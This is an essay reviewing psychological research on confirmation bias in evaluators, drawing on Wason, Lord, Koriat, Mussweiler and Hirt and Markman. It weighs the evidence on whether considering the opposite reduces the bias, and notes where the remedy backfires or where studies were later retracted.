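# Considering the opposite and accountability as remedies for confirmation bias in evaluators

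## Confirmation bias in evaluators and how a remedy is measured

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in favour of a belief one already holds. Psychologists have mostly studied it in students, but it matters most in evaluators, meaning people (or, increasingly, AI systems) whose task is to judge a claim, case, product or model on evidence. Examples include a detective investigating a suspect, an auditor going through a company's accounts, a risk analyst estimating the probability of a flood, and a tester deciding whether an AI system is fit for release.

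In *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) distinguishes a defence lawyer, who builds a one-sided case on purpose, from a biased evaluator, who does so without intending to and often without noticing. An evaluator can be biased without having a stake in the answer, since people also favour hypotheses they have no reason to care about. The bias is hard to treat because an evaluator who sincerely believes they are being fair may agree with an instruction to be fair and carry on as before.

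Confirmation bias also affects skilled professionals. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, the FBI matched a fingerprint on a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, an American Muslim from Oregon who had been on one of its watch lists. As Kassin, Dror and Kukucka recount in *The forensic confirmation bias* (2013), several FBI examiners and an examiner working for Mayfield's own defence agreed on the match. The Spanish authorities then matched the print to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The official reviews listed confirmation bias among the causes of the error, and the US government apologised and paid Mayfield two million dollars.

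Two remedies are often discussed. One is the instruction to consider the opposite, which Lord, Lepper and Preston tested in *Considering the opposite* (1984). Evaluators give reasons why their present judgment may be wrong, or ask themselves how they would interpret the same evidence if it supported the opposite conclusion. The other is accountability, where evaluators expect to have to explain or justify their judgment to others.

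To test whether either remedy works, researchers need to know what is going wrong and what would count as an improvement. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) follow a common division of the bias into how people search for, interpret, and weigh information.

### Search

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, gave 29 psychology undergraduates the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that these fitted a simple rule he had in mind. The rule, which they had to discover, was any three numbers in increasing order. Each student wrote down further sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason said whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. If the rule they announced was wrong, he told them so and they carried on,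 for up to 45 minutes.

Six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt. Twenty-two first announced a wrong rule, most often that the numbers go up in twos, and one never announced a rule. Wason then counted how many of each student's triples were inconsistent with the reasons the student had written down, and how many were consistent. The ratio of inconsistent to consistent triples averaged 1.79 among the six and 0.24 among the 22, which is roughly one inconsistent triple for every four consistent ones. The 22 also stopped sooner, after an average of 3.7 triples, compared with 8 for the six.

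One 19-year-old tried 1 3 5, then 16 18 20, then 99 101 103, and announced that the rule was adding two. When told this was wrong, she tried 1 5 9 and announced that the middle number is the average of the outer two, which was also wrong. After three more triples she announced that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third, which restates the previous rule. She gave up after 45 minutes. Most of the others did better once Wason had told them they were wrong. Of the 13 students who made only one false announcement, ten found the rule at the next attempt. But Wason pointed out that outside the laboratory there is no experimenter to tell people that their conclusion is false.

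The usual moral is that people look for confirmation when they should look for refutation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, object that this runs together two different things. What Wason's students did was to test cases they expected to fit, a habit that Klayman and Ha call the positive test strategy. Whether such a test can refute a hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis happens to sit in relation to the truth, which the person testing does not know. Take someone who believes the rule is "numbers going up by two":

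| True rule | Trying triples that go up by two | Trying triples that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers (Wason's rule) | The answer is always yes, so the error stays hidden | 2 4 7 gets a yes, which refutes the belief |
| Three even numbers | 1 3 5 gets a no, which refutes the belief | 4 6 2 gets a yes, which refutes the belief |
| Consecutive even numbers | 1 3 5 gets a no, which refutes the belief | The answer is always no, so the error stays hidden |

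Wason built his task to match the first row, where the positive test strategy is at its worst. In the third row it is the only strategy that works. The strategy is often sensible in ordinary research too. An astronomer with a theory about which stars have planets does well to observe those stars first, because if planets are rare, most other stars will have none whether or not the theory is right. Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues reviewed several fields in *Selective hypothesis testing* and similarly concluded that the habit contributes to many errors but is also, in many settings, an efficient way to reach a satisfactory judgment.

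I think the objection succeeds against the broad moral and leaves a narrower one standing.

A tester who believes that an AI model fails on long documents, and who tries only long documents, can discover that the model handles some of them but not that it also fails on short ones. Positive tests like these can show that a belief is too broad, but they miss that a belief is too narrow.

The objection also makes bias in search harder to measure. Nickerson reports Wetherick's 1962 criticism of Wason's task, which is that researchers cannot tell from a triple why someone chose it. A student who proposes 3 5 7 may be seeking support for "going up by two" or trying to rule out "even numbers". A count of confirming tests therefore measures bias only if the researcher knows which belief the person was testing.

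### Interpretation

An evaluator who looks at all the evidence may still judge it in a biased way. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, selected 48 Stanford undergraduates, half of them firm supporters of the death penalty and half firm opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The experimenters varied which method went with which finding. For each study, the students first saw only the result, then a description of the method along with critics' objections and replies to them.

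Supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated how well the researchers had done their work in two studies, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the study that favoured deterrence 1.5 and the other study −1.6, while opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. These ratings show biased assimilation, which is accepting evidence that fits one's view at face value while closely criticising evidence of equal quality that does not.

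When supporters had seen only the bare result of the unwelcome study, they reported moving 0.7 points against the death penalty. After reading the method and the objections, they reported that the same study had moved them 0.7 points in favour of it. The details gave them something to criticise. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, observed this process more directly in two experiments. People spent longer on arguments that went against their beliefs, worked harder to refute them, and then judged them weaker.

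Lord and colleagues also made a more famous claim, that mixed evidence drives the two camps further apart. Supporters said they had ended up 1.5 points more in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points more against. Later research has supported this claim much less than the first. The students were reporting how far they thought they had moved, and people may be poor judges of that. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found substantial biased assimilation, as well as polarization in the changes people reported on capital punishment. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that people do genuinely shift from a moderate to a more extreme position after mixed evidence, but infrequently.

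The 1979 design also lacked a comparison group, since every student saw the same mixture. Guess and Coppock (2018) added comparison groups in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* by randomly assigning people to pairs of studies that were both favourable to deterrence, both unfavourable, both inconclusive, or a mixture. The sample was 686 people, according to *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which corrects the printed version. Going from two unfavourable studies to two favourable ones raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among supporters and opponents alike. Opponents' support for the penalty itself hardly changed, but neither group moved against the evidence.

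In the same experiment, the 118 people who saw one study of each kind still rated the study that supported their view as better done, by 3.2 points among supporters and 2.8 among opponents. Those gaps are at least as wide as the ones from 1979. People can evidently rate unwelcome evidence lower and still shift their views towards it, so a researcher who measures only the ratings will miss that shift.

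### Weighing

How much should a piece of evidence move an evaluator? The standard answer uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

By Bayes' rule, the new odds on the claim equal the old odds multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the evidence doesn't change the odds, however well it fits the claim, because it would turn up just as often if the claim were false. Nickerson cites several experiments in which people considered only the top half of the fraction, asking whether the evidence fitted their hypothesis but not whether it fitted the alternative equally well.

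Suppose an evaluator has to decide whether a product is safe and starts at even odds. The first report is three times as likely if the product is safe as if it is not, so the odds go to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A second, equally strong report points the other way, with a likelihood ratio of 1/3. The two should cancel and bring the evaluator back to 50%. But the evaluator now thinks the product is probably safe and does not welcome the second report. They find fault with its sample and treat its ratio as 1/1.5. The odds end at 3 ÷ 1.5, or 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

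This error compounds. After three such pairs of reports, each balanced and each misread in the same way, the evaluator reaches 8 to 1, or 89%. Biased search can do as much harm with less effort, since an evaluator who never asks for the second report stays at 75%.

The students in the death-penalty experiment were not necessarily reasoning badly. Someone with good grounds for a belief has some reason to suspect a study that contradicts it, just as they would suspect a thermometer that showed 60°C in the living room. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, accepts that not every bias of this sort violates the norms of good reasoning. Guess and Coppock note that even polarization is compatible with Bayes' rule if people differ in how likely they think a given finding would be under each hypothesis.

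If half of all studies are sound and report the truth, and the other half are worthless and report either result at random, a favourable study has a likelihood ratio of 3 (0.75 divided by 0.25) and an unfavourable one has a ratio of 1/3. A reader who starts out 80% sure of the claim should then think a favourable study 62% likely to be sound, and an unfavourable one with exactly the same method only 29% likely. So rating the two studies differently doesn't prove that the reader is irrational. But the likelihood ratios already account for the chance that a study is worthless, and they are the same for every reader regardless of prior belief. After one study of each kind, the reader should be back at 80%. Anyone who ends up higher has used the prior belief twice, once as the starting point and again to discount the evidence against it.

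### What a remedy can improve

Researchers have judged remedies by at least five different outcomes, and a gain on one need not bring a gain on another.

The most direct measure is a bias score. Heerma van Voss and colleagues gave national risk analysts a set of questions, marked each answer 1 if it showed confirmation bias and 0 if it did not, and took the average. This score measures how people test a hypothesis and includes no forecasts that could be checked for accuracy. A second measure is the number of alternatives an evaluator considers, such as other suspects or other explanations for a fault. Considering more alternatives is not always better, because a long list of far-fetched ones can take time away from the one that matters.

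A third measure is accuracy. For yes-or-no verdicts, this is the share that prove correct. For probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), where lower is better. The biased evaluator who said 67% scores 0.11 if the product proves safe and 0.44 if it does not. A fair evaluator who said 50% scores 0.25 either way. When the evidence is balanced, the biased evaluator averages 0.28 over many cases, which is worse than the fair evaluator's 0.25. But the biased evaluator scores better whenever the product proves safe, so bias can look like good judgment when the favoured belief happens to be true. Telling the two apart takes many cases with known answers.

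A remedy can also remove bias while reducing accuracy. Suppose it makes the evaluator suspicious of everything, so that they treat a likelihood ratio of 3 as 1.5 and a ratio of 1/3 as 1/1.5. Equally strong reports on opposite sides now cancel as they should, so the bias is gone. But when two independent reports agree that the product is safe, the odds should rise from even to 9 to 1, or 90%, and this evaluator reaches only 2.25 to 1, or 69%, because they give both reports too little weight.

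Experiments on the 2-4-6 task also show that a change in measured bias doesn't always bring the expected change in success. Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 version by Tweney and colleagues in which the experimenter sorted triples into two named classes, DAX and MED, instead of answering yes or no. People ran even fewer negative tests than usual, which on Wason's interpretation means more bias, but they solved the problem far more often because they treated each class as a separate hypothesis. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar game with eleven language models. Overall, a higher ratio of tests that clashed with the model's hypothesis to tests that agreed with it was associated with more success. But when Qwen3-32B wrote out its reasoning before answering, its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14 while its success rate rose from 33% to 41%. With Llama-3.3-70B,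 instructions based on the DAX and MED version raised the ratio from 0.37 to 0.53, but the success rate stayed at about 20%.

Calibration, the fourth outcome, is agreement between stated confidence and the share of judgments that prove correct. An evaluator who says 70% about a hundred claims is well calibrated if around seventy of them are true. Good calibration does not require any ability to tell a good product from a faulty one. If half of all products are faulty, an evaluator who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25. A colleague who says 90% or 10% and is right four times in five is overconfident but far more useful, with a better Brier score of 0.17. A remedy that only makes people less confident might improve the colleague's calibration without helping them spot more faults.

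The last outcome is independence, the degree to which an evaluator's errors are not shared with other evaluators or with the party being judged. It can only be measured across a group of judgments. Three opinions that each carry a likelihood ratio of 3 justify odds of 27 to 1 if their errors are unrelated, but only about 3 to 1 if the second and third repeat the first. In the Mayfield case the FBI's examiners were nominally independent, but Kassin and colleagues note that they knew things about the case that made them suspicious of Mayfield, and that they had compared the print with his before properly analysing it on its own. A remedy might make each examiner a little less biased and still leave them all open to the same mistake, for instance if they all worked through the same list of counterarguments and it left out the possibility that mattered.

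## How arguing against one's own view changes a judgment

The advice to argue against one's own view comes from a theory that Lord and colleagues proposed in 1984. They suggested that several biases in judgment occur for the same reason, because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They credit Francis Bacon with noticing this first. If the theory is right, evaluators who merely try harder will do more one-sided thinking, so they need an instruction that changes what they think about.

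### Imagining the opposite result

Lord and colleagues tested the theory in two experiments with 150 participants. The first again examined how people assess new studies of the death penalty. The researchers asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated a study the same way if the same study had supported the other side.

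This instruction can expose a double standard. The product evaluator who gave an unwelcome safety report too little weight because of its sample may realise, on imagining that the same report had favoured the product, that they would have accepted the sample. The sample's quality does not depend on the result, so the unwelcome report deserves its full weight, which brings the probability that the product is safe back from 67% to 50%. A request to be fair does not prompt this comparison, so the evaluator, having found a real fault in the sample, sees nothing unfair in mentioning it.

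The second experiment examined how people search for evidence, using the questions participants chose to ask when testing an impression of someone's personality. Suppose the impression is that a stranger is outgoing. If asked what they enjoy about parties, almost anyone will mention something sociable, so the answer has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is weak evidence. A better question is one that outgoing and shy people would answer differently, and it is easier to think of one with a shy person in mind.

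The experimenters also got people to consider the opposite without telling them to, by using materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. An example would be a form that describes a shy person alongside an outgoing one.

In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced the bias more than asking participants to be fair did. Hirt and Markman (1995) summarise the result more strongly in *Multiple Explanation*, writing that asking participants to be unbiased did not reduce the bias at all.

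The comparison with a plain request matters because participants in experiments often try to do what they think the experimenter wants. A request to be fair and unbiased makes the experimenter's wishes more obvious than an instruction to imagine a different result does. If people had only been trying to please the experimenter, the plain request should have worked at least as well.

Some people can evidently correct the bias without instruction if they have enough reason to care about being wrong. Hirt and Markman point to a 1995 experiment by Schuette and Fazio, who told participants that their judgments would be compared with an expert panel's and that they might have to justify them to other participants. These participants showed no biased assimilation, although nobody had told them to consider the opposite.

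### Writing down reasons against one's own answer

In the death-penalty experiment, people assessed evidence that someone else had supplied. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, had earlier studied the evidence people find in their own memories. They gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers chose an answer and stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right.

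After a first set of questions, participants answered ten more. This time, before choosing, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rated how strong each reason was. They had about three minutes per question. The table gives the results for the 68 people who used the probability scale properly. Calibration error here is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct, so lower is better.

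| | Ordinary instructions | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence (the difference) | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Under ordinary instructions, the volunteers' Brier score was hardly better than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. Listing reasons improved the score, and somewhat less than half of the improvement came from better calibration. The rest came from getting more answers right and from better telling right answers from wrong ones, but neither of these gains was statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people became less overconfident, but only weak evidence that they became more accurate.

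Everyone listed reasons in the second half of the session, so practice might explain the result. Writing anything at all might also make people take the task more seriously. Koriat and colleagues addressed both possibilities with 200 new volunteers, who answered 30 questions in the ordinary way and then 30 more under one of three instructions. After choosing an answer, some wrote the best reason for it, some the best reason against it, and some one of each.

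Calibration did not improve steadily from one set of questions to the next, which counts against practice as the explanation. Writing a reason in favour made almost no difference (overconfidence went from 9.8 points to 9.4), which counts against effort and suggests that people think of supporting reasons anyway. Writing a reason against cut the calibration error from 0.015 to 0.009, a statistically significant change. Overconfidence also fell, from 7.4 points to 5.2, but that drop was not significant.

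Koriat and colleagues concluded that only the contradicting reasons helped, because people who wrote one reason of each kind showed no significant improvement. But their calibration error fell from 0.012 to 0.006, the same drop as among people who wrote only a contradicting reason. Only the second drop was statistically significant, which is weak evidence that the two instructions differ.

But other evidence suggests that a mixed list works less well. Koriat and colleagues had another group of 44 people write one reason for each answer before choosing, and their calibration did not improve. The researchers also found that the contradicting reasons in mixed lists often only qualified the supporting ones. For example, someone who writes "I remember the Sabines from a book about Rome" may add "but I might be misremembering the book". The addition looks like a counterargument, but the writer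 has not considered whether the answer might be India.

Even people who only had to write counterarguments found it hard to come up with proper ones. Of the 66 volunteers asked to argue against their own view, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons supporting it. The researchers left these 11 out of the main analysis, but the improvement remained significant when they were included.

### A price suggested by someone else

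Some of the most quoted evidence for considering the opposite comes from research on anchoring, a related bias in which a number pulls later estimates toward it. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman showed people a number from a wheel of fortune and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower. People who saw 65 then estimated 45% on average, and people who saw 10 estimated 25%.

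Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, explain anchoring as a one-sided search of memory. Someone who hears that a car might be worth 5,000 marks tests that possibility by recalling facts that fit it, such as the car's good condition. Those facts are then the easiest to remember when the person makes an estimate. This search closely resembles the search for confirming evidence, but anchoring experiments provide only indirect evidence about confirmation bias, because nobody in them starts out believing the number. Unlike a detective who has already named a suspect, a mechanic loses nothing by abandoning a price that a customer mentioned a minute ago.

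In the main test, an experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 car experts, 44 mechanics and 16 dealers, all with more than five years in the job. He said he was wondering whether a dent was worth repairing and asked what the car was worth. He mentioned to half of them that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks, and to the other half that it should sell for about 5,000. Each expert said whether that was too high or too low and then gave an estimate. Before the estimate, he also told half of the experts that a friend thought his price was wrong, and asked them for arguments against it.

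Among the experts who were not asked to argue against the suggested price, those who heard 5,000 marks valued the car at 3,563 and those who heard 2,800 valued it at 2,520, a gap of 1,043 marks. Among those who did argue against it, the valuations were 3,130 and 2,783, a gap of 347. Arguing against the price therefore reduced the gap by about two-thirds. By comparison, Mussweiler and colleagues cite earlier work in which neither a prize for accuracy nor a warning about the bias reduced anchoring.

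Whether the estimates became more accurate depends on which valuation they are compared with. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks for an owner selling it to a dealer and 4,500 for a customer buying it from one. Arguing brought both groups closer to 3,300, but it moved the experts who had heard the high price further from 4,500.

The friend's opinion makes the result harder to interpret. Mechanics may have hesitated to contradict a customer until they heard that someone else already had. Mussweiler and colleagues reply that politeness cannot explain why estimates also rose after the low price, since few owners would mind hearing that their car is worth more. But mechanics could also have taken the friend's opinion as a hint that the price was wrong, which would raise estimates after the low price and lower them after the high one.

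Their second study avoided the problem by leaving out the friend and telling 31 students that a random mechanism had chosen the numbers. The students estimated the chance that Chancellor Kohl would win the next German election and the chance that the opposition leader, Oskar Lafontaine, would become a candidate. They first compared each chance with 20% or 80%. Some then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it would not, and some listed none.

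Arguing for the event raised students' estimates by about half a standard deviation, and arguing against it lowered them by about as much, whichever number they had seen. The gap between the estimates of students who saw the high number and those who saw the low one did not change reliably. Arguing moved estimates in the direction of the argument, so it reduces a bias only if the argument happens to go against that bias. It can also overcorrect. Students who saw 80% and argued against the event gave lower estimates, on average, than students who saw 20% and argued for it, although each group had only about ten students. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people who correct for an influence that does not exist can make an accurate judgment worse.

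Researchers have found similar results with hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one had known it would happen. Roese and Vohs (2012) conclude in a review that encouraging people to consider other causal explanations for an outcome can reduce the bias. Koriat and colleagues describe earlier work by Slovic and Fischhoff, in which people wrote briefly how they would have explained an outcome that did not happen. This greatly reduced the bias, whereas Fischhoff had found that urging people to work harder did not.

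### Rival explanations

These experiments show that arguing the other side changes judgments, but not how. There are at least four possible explanations.

Mussweiler and colleagues explain their results by suggesting that people judge by what they can readily remember, and that someone who has just argued the other side more easily remembers facts on both sides. If this explanation is right, a judgment will become less biased only if the facts people remember become more balanced.

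If people average two outcomes after seeing a case for each, their judgment should fall halfway between them, and they should feel confident about it.

**Uncertainty.** Explaining two incompatible outcomes leaves people confused. They move their answers to the middle of the researcher's scale, whichever two outcomes they explained, and they should report low confidence.

Hirt and Markman's own proposal is **simulation**. People who find a second outcome easy to explain realise that the event is less predictable than they thought. They then imagine further outcomes that nobody asked them about and favour the one that is easiest to imagine. Their judgment should end up close to that of people who never explained anything, and their confidence should stay high.

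Hirt and Markman used a question with three possible answers because, with only two, a judgment in the middle of the scale could reflect either averaging or uncertainty. They gave students case histories of one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter and asked whether a taste for risk is related to success in the job positively, negatively or not at all. Some students explained why one of these answers might be true, others explained two in turn, and a control group did arithmetic problems instead. All 307 students then gave their own view on a scale from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), where 7 meant no relationship.

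The control group averaged 8.2. Explaining a single relationship pulled people towards it, to 5.9 for a negative relationship, 8.1 for none and 10.1 for a positive one. Averaging those figures in pairs gives a prediction for the people who explained two:

| Relationships explained | Averaging predicts | Uncertainty predicts | Simulation predicts | Result, for each order of explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
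| Negative and none | 7.0 | 7 | about 8.2 | 8.2 and 8.5 |
| Negative and positive | 8.0 | 7 | about 8.2 | 8.9 and 8.7 |
| Positive and none | 9.1 | 7 | about 8.2 | 8.6 and 8.4 |

Averaging predicts a spread of about two points between the top and bottom rows, but there was almost none. Uncertainty predicts 7, but every group was reliably above it. People who explained two relationships were as confident as the others, and they hedged about as often when giving their reasons (27%, compared with 23% of those who explained one). In those reasons, they were as likely to mention a relationship they had not explained as one they had. These results fit simulation better than averaging or uncertainty.

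The same experiment shows how a remedy can reduce a bias without improving accuracy. Hirt and Markman had designed the case histories to contain no relationship between risk-taking and success. The second explanation undid the effect of the first, but people returned to the control group's view that risk-takers make slightly better firefighters instead of recognizing that the case histories showed no relationship.

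Recall could still account for the effect, because explaining a second outcome might have reminded people of different facts. To test this, Hirt and Markman gave 548 students a report on two school football teams, Norwood and Medway, which were about to play each other. Some students explained a narrow win and a convincing win by the same team, in either order. Both explanations draw on facts that favour that team, so recall should stay lopsided, and it did. Among the recalled facts that favoured either team, 69% favoured Medway for people who explained two Medway wins, compared with 62% in the control group.

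If the recall explanation were right, people who explained two wins by the same team should have kept favouring that team. Their predictions were significantly less biased than those of people who had explained only a convincing win, and did not differ reliably from the control group's. The correlation between what people remembered and what they predicted averaged 0.36 among those who explained a single outcome, but was −0.11 among those who explained two wins by the same team. Balanced recall therefore does not seem necessary for reducing the bias. The correction may have been incomplete, though. On a standardised scale where higher numbers favour Medway, people who explained two Medway wins were at 0.10, roughly halfway between the control group (−0.17) and those who explained only a convincing Medway win (0.40).

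The simulation explanation does not fit every result either. In the German election study, the content of the arguments mattered, since arguments for an event raised estimates and arguments against it lowered them. The recall explanation predicts this. Uncertainty does not easily explain it, because students who had seen 20% and then argued against the event moved their estimates further from the middle.

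The general-knowledge experiment, on the other hand, offers some support for the uncertainty explanation. Koriat and colleagues compared people's confidence in each answer with the strength of the reasons they had written. Confidence rose with the strength of the reasons for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.56) but was unrelated to the strength of the reasons against it (0.00) or of those for the rejected answer (0.03). People were less confident overall after writing contrary reasons, but a strong objection lowered their confidence in a particular answer no more than a weak one did. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to contradict oneself lowers confidence in general.

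How considering the opposite changes a judgment is still an open question. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, give increased uncertainty and a reduced use of simulation as the suggested mechanisms. Hirt and Markman had argued nearly the reverse on both points. Given these results, different tasks most likely involve different processes. Asking whether one would have accepted a study with the opposite result checks for double standards and requires no search of memory and no alternative outcome. An estimate of a car's value depends heavily on which facts come to mind. A forecast with several possible winners gives people more room to imagine other outcomes.

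### Whether the alternative has to be the opposite

Hirt and Markman's firefighter experiment suggests that the alternative people consider need not be the direct opposite of their view. People who had explained a positive relationship lost their bias just as fully when they went on to explain no relationship as when they explained a negative one. In the football experiment, explaining a different version of the same team's win was enough. This is useful to evaluators because many of their questions have no single opposite. The opposite of "this suspect did it" is "someone else did", which gives an investigator little to work with until they think of a particular person.

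The alternative has to be plausible. Early in the 1993 season, Hirt and Markman gave 115 people who knew about baseball reports on the seven teams in one division. All but the control group explained how the Montreal Expos might finish first, and some then did the same for a second team. The second team was either the St. Louis Cardinals or the Chicago Cubs, who both had a reasonable chance, or the Florida Marlins, who were in their first season and whom the control group expected to finish last or close to it.

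| Teams explained | Estimated chance that the Expos would finish first |
|---|---|
| None (control group) | 46% |
| Expos only | 69% |
| Expos, then Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then another team of one's own choice | 45% |
| Expos, then Marlins | 64% |

Explaining a Marlins win as well as an Expos win had no reliable effect on people's confidence in their predictions for the Expos, compared with explaining only an Expos win. Across the groups that explained a second team's win, the less likely people thought that team was to win, the higher they rated the Expos' chances.

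This experiment also provides the most direct evidence for simulation. People who explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs afterwards ranked the Philadelphia Phillies at about second place, compared with third among people who had explained only the Expos. They did not rank the team they had explained any higher. Nobody had asked them about the Phillies, who were leading the division at the time and went on to win it. Explaining one credible rival seems to have reminded people of another, better one.

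In all three of these experiments, participants had favoured the Expos, or a link between risk-taking and success, for only a matter of minutes, and only because the experimenters had asked them to explain it. Of the experiments described here, only the one on the death penalty dealt with a conviction that participants already held. A plausible alternative may be harder to find in such cases, because it has to seem plausible to the person explaining it. A detective who is certain of a suspect's guilt may find every other suspect about as implausible as the baseball fans found the Marlins. If so, the exercise would be least useful to the evaluators with the greatest need for it, and could leave them as confident as before.

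## When considering the opposite fails or does harm

The experiments that made the case for considering the opposite date from 1980 to 2000, before psychologists commonly published their study plans in advance. *Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023) is a stricter test because it is a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews and accepts before anyone knows the results, so researchers can't drop an analysis because it came out badly.

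The researchers compared a control group with groups that received one of three remedies: considering the opposite, education about the bias, or a social-norms message, which appeals to what other people do or approve of. They measured biased assimilation and selective exposure (choosing to look mainly at information that agrees with one's view).

The control group showed both selective exposure and biased assimilation. The social-norms message reduced selective exposure, but the researchers found little evidence that considering the opposite or education did. None of the three remedies significantly reduced biased assimilation.

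This result on information search conflicts with the 1984 experiments less than it seems to. Participants in 1984 chose questions about someone's personality, and thinking of the opposite personality can suggest a better question. But someone choosing between an article that supports their view and one that opposes it already knows the other side exists. They may skip the opposing article because they expect it to be annoying or wrong, and thinking about the opposite view does nothing to change that expectation. Hearing that other people read both sides might change it, which would explain why only the social-norms message worked.

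The difference in results on biased assimilation is harder to explain, because both studies measured it. Part of the difference may be due to chance. The two 1984 experiments together split 150 participants into groups that received different instructions. In groups that small, only a large difference reaches statistical significance, so published significant results tend to overstate the true effect.

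The wording of the instruction may matter too. The 1984 instruction was to imagine the same study with the opposite result, which directs attention straight to the double standard. Researchers also use the name "consider the opposite" for a general request to think about the other side, which leaves people to find that comparison themselves.

The non-significant 2023 result does not rule out that the method slightly reduces biased assimilation. Three quite different remedies also failed on the same measure, so the measure may have been hard to shift. But an organisation estimating the effect of adding the instruction to its procedures should give more weight to the registered report, because the journal did not select it for a favourable result.

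### When counterarguments are hard to find

Considering the opposite might also leave people more convinced. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) studied this possibility with hindsight bias. Students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. The researchers then asked them to list either two or ten thoughts about how the losing side could have won.

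In the first experiment, 56 students estimated the probability of the outcome that had not happened. In the second, 79 students estimated how likely they would have thought the actual outcome was if they hadn't been told it. The table converts both estimates into the probability students gave to the reported winner, so higher numbers mean more hindsight bias.

| | Not told who won | Told, no list | Told, two thoughts | Told, ten thoughts |
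|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45% | no such group | 55% | 76% |
| Second experiment | 48% | 58% | 54% | 68% |

Few students in the ten-thought groups listed all ten. These groups averaged 6.7 thoughts in the first experiment and 8.8 in the second. They still listed several times as many ways for the other side to win as the two-thought groups did, yet they found the actual result more inevitable.

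Sanna and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task. Students who struggled to think of other ways the war could have gone concluded that there were few. In the second experiment, the ten-thought group rated the task as much harder than the two-thought group (a median of 6 compared with 3, on a scale where 7 is very difficult).

The idea came from a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and others, in which people recalled either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively. Those who recalled twelve rated themselves as less assertive, despite having more examples. The pattern reversed when people could blame the difficulty of recalling examples on music playing in the background. This reversal suggests that people were reacting to what they took the difficulty to mean. If they had simply run out of good examples and been put off by the weak ones, the music should have made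 no difference.

Difficulty finding reasons against a judgment can be legitimate evidence for it. An evaluator who looks for a reason why a product might be dangerous and can't find even one has some grounds for thinking it safe, because the search is more likely to fail if the product is safe. But evaluators go wrong when they treat every difficulty this way. Ten reasons are hard to find whether or not the evaluator is right, so failing to find ten has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change the odds.

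People seem able to correct for a task's difficulty if they notice why it is hard. Schwarz has said that in his early studies, when a task was too blatantly difficult, people blamed the task and drew no conclusion about themselves. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (2003), Sanna and Schwarz had people list either 4 or 12 thoughts about other possible results of a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election. Listing 12 increased hindsight bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. Experts have less reason to make that attribution, so the exercise could backfire most on them. For example, a detective who knows a case thoroughly and can't think of another suspect may reasonably feel that there isn't one.

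The evidence that a short list helps is weaker than the evidence that a long one hurts. In the second experiment, students who listed two thoughts gave the actual winner a 54% chance of winning, which was not significantly less than the 58% given by students who listed none.

All of Sanna's experiments also call for caution. He resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012, after the researcher Uri Simonsohn reported odd statistical patterns in his work. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* reports that journals retracted eight of his papers, including one on how feelings of ease affect judgments of the past.

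The backfire paper had not been retracted when the psychologist Uli Schimmack examined it in a blog post, Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021). Schimmack looked at nine effects from six of Sanna's papers on ease of recall. All nine were larger than one standard deviation, whereas he takes the typical effect in this kind of research to be about 0.4. He calculated that chance alone was very unlikely to make Sanna's results differ so much from other researchers' results, and he found no credible replications of these studies. The backfire paper's figures fit his description, since the difference between listing two and ten thoughts works out at about 1.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 1.1 in the second.

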